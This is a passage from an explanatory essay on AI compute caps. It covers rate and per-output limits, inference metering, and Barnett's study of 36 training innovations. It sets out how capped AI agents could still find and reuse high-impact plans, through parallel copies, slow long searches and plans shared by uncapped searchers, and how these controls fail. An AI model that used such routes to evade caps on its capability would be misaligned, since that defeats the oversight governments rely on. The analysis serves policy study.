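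Work by people and other systems is harder to measure in computing operations. If a chemist tells an agent which thousand substances to ignore, the chemist's reasoning adds nothing to the operation count. The agent may also use a search engine's index or a planning program that someone else runs. Aguirre's rate limit would include some of this help because it treats connected neural networks and other software as one system, but no compute cap can include the chemist's reasoning.

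Agents can search in parallel without anyone organising it. If a thousand customers each ask an agent for ideas about the same problem, the agents make a thousand times as many tries as they would for one customer, and any of the customers may receive the plan that works. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. In the example, a million copies, each with its own cap, would together find about a thousand high-impact plans. A cap on each agent therefore does not limit what all agents find together. Society is exposed to that total, so whoever sets the cap has to divide an acceptable total by the number of agents.

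A rate cap has the same weakness over time. It only delays the search, and one that takes a thousand days still finishes in under three years. MIRI makes a similar calculation for training. Its agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, which could reach $10^{24}$ operations in 730 days. MIRI notes that such a run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. Delay is useful if people use the time to notice what is happening, or if the situation changes so much that earlier tries no longer help. A plan that arrives three years late may be worthless if it depends on an epidemic or a market panic, but it may work as well as before if it depends on a lasting weakness in a power grid.

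### Counting each use of a model

Closing these gaps would require measuring the compute used to run models as well as to train them. Existing laws do little to measure the compute used to run them. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in a revoked US executive order apply only to training. Ord notes that the code of practice accompanying the EU act is a partial exception, because it requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference into account.

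Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and judged that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. The four providers in the study charge by the token, so they count the tokens in each request, and they separately report the tokens a model used for reasoning. Providers also limit how much a customer can use per minute. A regulator could base a per-output cap or a rate cap on these counts and limits.

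However, a billing meter counts requests, and one search can extend over many of them. To measure the whole search, the provider would have to work out which requests belong together, including those from different customers, by looking closely at what people ask. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs. The ratings also cover only what large commercial providers offer, not models that people run on their own computers. Ansari rates none of the twenty methods as adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself.

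Governments that set compute thresholds currently rely on figures that developers report themselves. Chips could do the counting instead. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. A tamper-resistant meter still needs research. One estimate in the paper is that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it.

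### Why a plan that is easy to check is easy to reuse

A compute cap does not count a search that ended before the cap began, even if its meters are perfect. In the example, an uncapped searcher needs $10^{23}$ operations on average to find a high-impact plan, but a capped agent that later reads the plan needs at most $10^{14}$ to check it. If the cap were lowered a thousandfold, the agent could still check a thousand such plans. A cap low enough to prevent it from checking even one would also prevent it from writing a page of text.

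Premise 2, that checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one, therefore both supports and weakens the hardness argument. An agent working alone must spend most of its computation on search, but other agents can confirm and reuse the result with very little. If a check took $10^{21}$ operations, the capped agent could not confirm the published plan, and would have to trust whoever wrote it or act without knowing whether it works. If checks are easy, the argument also requires that nobody outside the cap has found such a plan and shared it. A single uncapped searcher is enough to break this condition, and every capped agent that learns of the plan can then use it.

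How long a plan stays useful depends on what it relies on. A plan that exploits a flaw in one bank's software stops working once the bank fixes the flaw, and some plans require a position or a sum of money that their reader does not have. General methods last longer because they work on many targets. Familiar means of influence, such as money and office, also last longer, and they take no search to find.

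A trained model is a reusable result of search. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that the internal numbers of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training. If a country trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, other countries might be unable to confirm that every copy was gone. He therefore considers it far easier to prevent such a model from being trained than to restrict its use afterwards.

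New training methods may be the clearest example of reuse. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. The experiments in the original paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 1/25,000 of the amount at which MIRI's ban begins. Every later developer could adopt the design without repeating the search.

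### Barnett's study of 36 training innovations

The transformer might be an exception. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computation such discoveries usually take. It lists 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in training those models or their predecessors. The study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a compute cap would stop people from finding something valuable.

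For each innovation, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the operations used to train every model in the paper, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. Four of the results show how much the requirements varied:

| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
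| Byte-pair encoding | Splitting text into tokens | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | 23 |
| Transformer | Network design | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Faster calculation inside a transformer | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Sharing the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

He then counted how many of the innovations fell below various limits. About half fell below the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half also fell below the speed of eight H100s, which together perform roughly 8,000 trillion operations per second. The first three innovations in the table fit within that speed. ZeRO exceeds it but would have passed any cap on total operations, so it matters which kind of cap a government chooses.

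Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. They included faster ways of doing a calculation without changing the result. Researchers can check such an improvement without training a whole model, by showing mathematically that the result is the same and measuring the speed in a short run. Here again, a cap can prevent less because checking is easy.

Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the number of operations per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year, but chips' performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continued, the median innovation in this group would take $10^{24}$ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress noticeably.

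The trend does not prove that later innovations needed more computation. Researchers who have more chips tend to run larger experiments, and Barnett found that total operations rose with the speed of the available hardware. Some of the growth may come from discoveries becoming harder, and some from researchers using the extra hardware because it was available.

The study's largest omission is failed work. Researchers usually publish the experiments that led to a success, not the ones they gave up on, so Barnett's totals understate the computation they used. He gives $10^{21}$ operations a month as an example of a cap. The published transformer experiments would use 4 per cent of one month's allowance. If including unpublished work raised that total a hundredfold, the project would have taken four months, so the cap would have delayed it but hardly prevented it. For an innovation whose published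 experiments took $10^{23}$ operations, the same multiplier would turn about eight years into more than eight hundred.

Barnett also counted each paper separately, without the earlier research it built on. The transformer relied on years of work on neural networks, and a cap during those years might have slowed some of that work. The count also leaves out the larger experiments that some innovations later needed to confirm that they worked at full scale. Both omissions make a cap look less effective than it might have been.

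The totals may also overstate the computation that each discovery required, because the researchers had no cap and so had little reason to use less. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner or used slower hardware for longer.

The figure of one half also gives every innovation equal weight. Progress would have slowed by much less than half if the surviving innovations included the most useful ones, and by more than half if they were mostly minor. The study leaves out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and techniques that developers apply after the main stage of training. Barnett concludes that a compute cap alone is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The evidence supports this for moderately strict caps but is less informative about caps far below the level of GPT-2.

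For premise 5, the most important omission may be the human thinking behind these innovations, which no correction to the totals would add. A cap would have counted the experiments that tested people's ideas, but not the reading, conversation and guesswork that decided which ideas were worth testing. A good researcher can choose ideas so well that very few experiments are needed. An AI agent that has to generate the ideas itself would use operations for that part of the search too, so a cap might restrict it more than these figures suggest, unless it had learned to choose good ideas in training.

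### Whether caps encourage more efficient algorithms

Barnett also discusses the objection that his own side's policy, a cap, may encourage discoveries that weaken it. Researchers with unlimited chips can improve a model by making it larger. If a cap rules this out, they have more reason to look for methods that take little computation to discover and use. He thinks a strong cap could plausibly shift research this way.

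The objection identifies a real incentive, but a cap can also slow research. If scarcity makes researchers twice as good at choosing experiments but leaves them with a hundredth of the computation, progress may still slow. The size of the incentive is unknown, because nobody has observed how AI research adapts to a strict worldwide cap, and Barnett's data come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips.

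Advocates of caps reply that research should be limited too. Scher and colleagues give three reasons. Algorithms keep improving, so ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. A single discovery can also improve AI suddenly, as the transformer did, and leave governments no time to respond. And researchers might find a new approach to AI that needs far less computation than neural networks do.

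Their agreement would therefore ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. For training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, inspectors would also confirm that developers used only approved methods.

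Such restrictions might protect premise 4, that the computation needed for the search does not fall faster than the cap tightens. But they depend on finding the people who do the research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that the restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build systems that can.

The other reply is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Aguirre thinks a lower limit may become necessary, and MIRI says its thresholds can be updated. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says a threshold must come down if developers become able to train dangerous models below it. If the threshold for MIRI's ban fell threefold each year, the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, it would reach $10^{22}$ operations in a little over four years. The cluster of 16 H100s that now needs 730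 days to reach the limit would then need about a week. Each reduction brings smaller groups of chips under the rules. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Aguirre accepts that computation may eventually become a poor guide to danger, in which case governments would have to regulate systems by their abilities or risks.

Barnett adds that governments would have to monitor inference if a dangerous model existed. This is a much larger task than monitoring training, because running a model takes so few chips. To avoid this, the MIRI proposals call for action before anyone trains such a model.

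Neither reply can remove research that is already published. MIRI acknowledges that its agreement would be a gamble that $10^{24}$ operations are too few to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. A commenter on its post thinks $10^{20}$ operations, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough. The commenter adds that enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, so any plan should avoid depending on one.
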